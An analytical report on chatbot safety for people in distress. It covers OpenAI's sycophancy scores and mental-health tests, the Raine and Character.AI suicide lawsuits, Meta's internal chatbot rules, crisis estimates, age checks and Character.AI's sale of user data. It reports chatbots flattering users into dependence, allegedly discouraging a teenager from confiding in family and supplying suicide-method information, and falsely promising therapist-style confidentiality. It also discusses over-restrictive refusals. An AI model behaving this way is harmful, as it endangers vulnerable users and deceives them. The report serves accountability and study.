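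OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training GPT-5, released that August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

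Even a safeguard that never weakened would fail more often over a long conversation. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to 0.5% of risky messages, so that it passes 99.5% of single-answer tests. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 200 such messages is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A chatbot's tendency to agree and a user's emotional reliance on it can increase the risk to people in distress. A user who finds the chatbot comforting may return more often and confide in other people less, which leads to the long conversations in which safeguards are weakest. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could strengthen this belief without breaking any rule against giving dangerous instructions.

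Companies also have a commercial reason to want users to return. OpenAI says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked strategy paper from 2025 that listed interactions with real people among ChatGPT's competitors. Company research on persuasion and addictive features was scarce, so developers had few established tests.

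### The cases against OpenAI and Character.AI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, on 11 April that year. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot have contributed. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) blames earlier versions of GPT-4o, which it also describes as sycophantic.

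The complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was using it nearly four hours a day by March. It says the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. The weekly number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. If this is correct, the classifier detected much of the danger, but its warnings led to no effective action. It was also unreliable, since the complaint says it gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a risk score of zero.

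The Raines also say that single-question tests hid the problem. They point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in OpenAI's older test, but 73.5% in a newer one with many turns. The comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because OpenAI deliberately made the newer test harder in other ways. But OpenAI replaced the older test because recent models got nearly perfect scores on it and it no longer revealed much, which supports the Raines' basic complaint.

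OpenAI's written rules are also in dispute. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to listen supportively and never "change or quit the conversation". But the older rule, as the complaint reproduces it, only required ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which need not include a user's statement that he feels suicidal. The newer rules still prohibited encouraging self-harm, but made it harder for the model to end the conversation.

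OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement on mental health lawsuits against the company because early court filings often leave out relevant circumstances. By then a California court had combined several of these cases into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

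Character.AI let users create and talk to fictional characters, some of which acted as friends, therapists or romantic partners. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued, accusing the company of causing his death through sexual and emotional abuse, and other families also sued. Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to a later article by Harrison Dupré, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

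### What Meta's written rules allowed

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Senator Markey's office quotes one of its rules: "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Gizmodo, the document defined what Meta would tolerate, not necessarily what it considered ideal.

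Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as quoted by PC Gamer. Markey objected that Meta had changed the rules only when a journalist found them.

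The Reuters report shows what the policy permitted, but not how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children. More testing would not have solved the problem with the policy, because a tester following the document would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. The same document allowed chatbots to demean people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. Meta did not comment on that rule. The company had failed on both an older concern and a newer one, with no sign that attention to one had come at the other's expense.

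### Clinicians' advice and new tests

OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors for its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that these clinicians wrote model answers, rated the chatbot's replies and advised on detailed guides to good and bad responses. The guides covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI defines unhealthy reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. If a user says he prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT should now respond warmly but encourage him to spend time with people.

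Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings, so even experts often disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress.

OpenAI's automated tests showed larger gains. It added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard set it runs before a release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results, and OpenAI reported further ones in its GPT-5.1 card:

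| Share of replies that passed | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, October card | 27.3% | 92.6% | not tested |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 card | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance, October card | 50.7% | 97.6% | not tested |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 card | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The first results probably overstate the improvement because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a model fails one prompt in ten at random and testers keep only the failures, its initial score on those prompts is zero, but the same model would pass about 90% of them on a second run. As with the image cards, the tests also changed between cards, and the same August model's score on emotional reliance rose 18 points. Within the later card, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on both subjects.

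In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company said its GPT-5 reasoning model applied safety rules more consistently. But in the GPT-5.1 card, that model passed 46.6% of the mental health test, which was better than the August default model but only about half the score of the default model released in October.

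The October update also improved OpenAI's scores on hate and harassment, so the work on distress did not visibly weaken those safeguards. The addendum includes no test of whether ChatGPT serves different groups equally well.

OpenAI tested long conversations using realistic situations in which its models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. In May 2026 it addressed risks that become clear only across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in another days later, ChatGPT can use the note to connect the two.

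OpenAI says the share of safe replies in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". It gives no starting rate, so this could mean an increase from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The gain for harm to others in the same kind of conversation was 16%. Across separate chats, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

### Refusing or continuing to talk

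The Raines want OpenAI to restore a firm refusal to engage with users about self-harm. Their complaint also cites a September 2025 open letter from clinicians. The clinicians recommended that when a user makes any suicidal statement, ChatGPT should say at once that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line.

A chatbot that refuses to discuss a person's distress may turn away someone who has told no one else about it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and suggest a crisis line while continuing the conversation. Broad restrictions also affect people who are not in crisis. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's caution had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now relax most of the restrictions.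 The Raines' complaint quotes this statement as evidence that OpenAI still puts engagement first.

By May 2026, OpenAI was trying to reserve extra caution for conversations with signs of danger. In its tests, people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the safety summaries, which suggests that the summaries did not make everyday chats worse. But OpenAI's tests measure what the chatbot says and do not track what happens to the person afterwards, so they cannot show whether a supportive conversation or a prompt refusal saves more lives.

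### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three problems. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of the percentages into people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users at the time. The same calculation gives the third:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
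| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so they do not add up to the number of people in difficulty.

OpenAI produced the estimates by applying its written guides to real conversations. It warns that they include false alarms, the same problem that rare abuse causes for image classifiers. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users really expressed suicidal intent. A detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged just 0.07% of everyone else would produce these numbers:

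| | Suicidal intent | No suicidal intent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800,000 | 799,200,000 |
| Flagged | 640,000 | about 559,000 |
| Not flagged | 160,000 | about 798,641,000 |

The total flagged would again be about 1.2 million, but nearly half of the flags would be wrong, and the detector would have missed 160,000 real cases. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so 1.2 million is better read as a rough estimate than an exact count.

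In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new crisis rates. At the earlier rate of 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people, though the rate may well have changed as the users and the chatbot changed.

None of these figures shows how many crises ChatGPT caused. City AM's *ChatGPT* raises the question of whether people develop suicidal thoughts because of AI or turn to it when they are already in crisis. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The cause is also unclear in the study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked heavier use to greater loneliness, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

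Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs because many conversations never reach a court. The Raines found their son's conversations by searching his devices after his death. Families who never look, or who can't unlock the phone, have no case to bring, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. A saved conversation in a court record can still show that a safeguard failed, even if nobody can prove that the failure caused a death.

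### Parental controls, age and privacy

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, influence how ChatGPT responds and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI later added Trusted Contact, a similar feature that lets users over 18 choose someone to be notified.

The Raines call the parental controls superficial because they are optional and teenagers can open accounts without permission. In their complaint, they cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls in minutes, and they say the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI says parents of linked accounts do get alerts about acute distress. Even if the alerts work well, they cannot help teenagers whose parents have not linked accounts.

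Age prediction lets OpenAI apply its stricter rules for under-18s to those teenagers too, but some predictions will be wrong. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. One million minors would get the adult version, and 4.5 million adults would get the restricted one.

Adults can correct such mistakes if the company lets them prove their age, but this usually means giving it more personal information. In his October post, Altman promised fuller age checks from December 2025 and said that verified adults would then be able to generate erotica. This made mistakes about minors more serious, because a teenager whom the system took for an adult could get access to erotica as well as miss safety messages. The state lawsuits reflect the same conflict between checking age and protecting privacy,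 accusing OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children.

Monitoring conversations for signs of crisis also intrudes on users' privacy. In August 2025, OpenAI said human reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat to others, but that it did not report self-harm cases to them because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. Such errors could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as dangerous because of something they never said.

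### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits over harm to minors had been expensive, but Harrison Dupré reports that the company also spent more on running its chatbots than it earned.

The sale raised a new privacy problem because the company's most valuable assets included its users' conversations. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The first bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its $10 million offer to open the auction. The judge required Character.AI to reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named the investment firm Octave Advisors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy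 limits on the buyer, and forty-two attorneys general objected.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI says that the buyer will keep the service running and that adults' chats will transfer so they can continue using them. The deal excludes all accounts and data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

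Excluding minors' accounts addresses much of the states' objection, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 might still have their conversations transferred. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, also asks whether the company built its models from data it had no right to collect or use. The models are part of the sale, and deleting a child's account does not remove what a model may have learned from it. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI made the models. He also describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared confidential.
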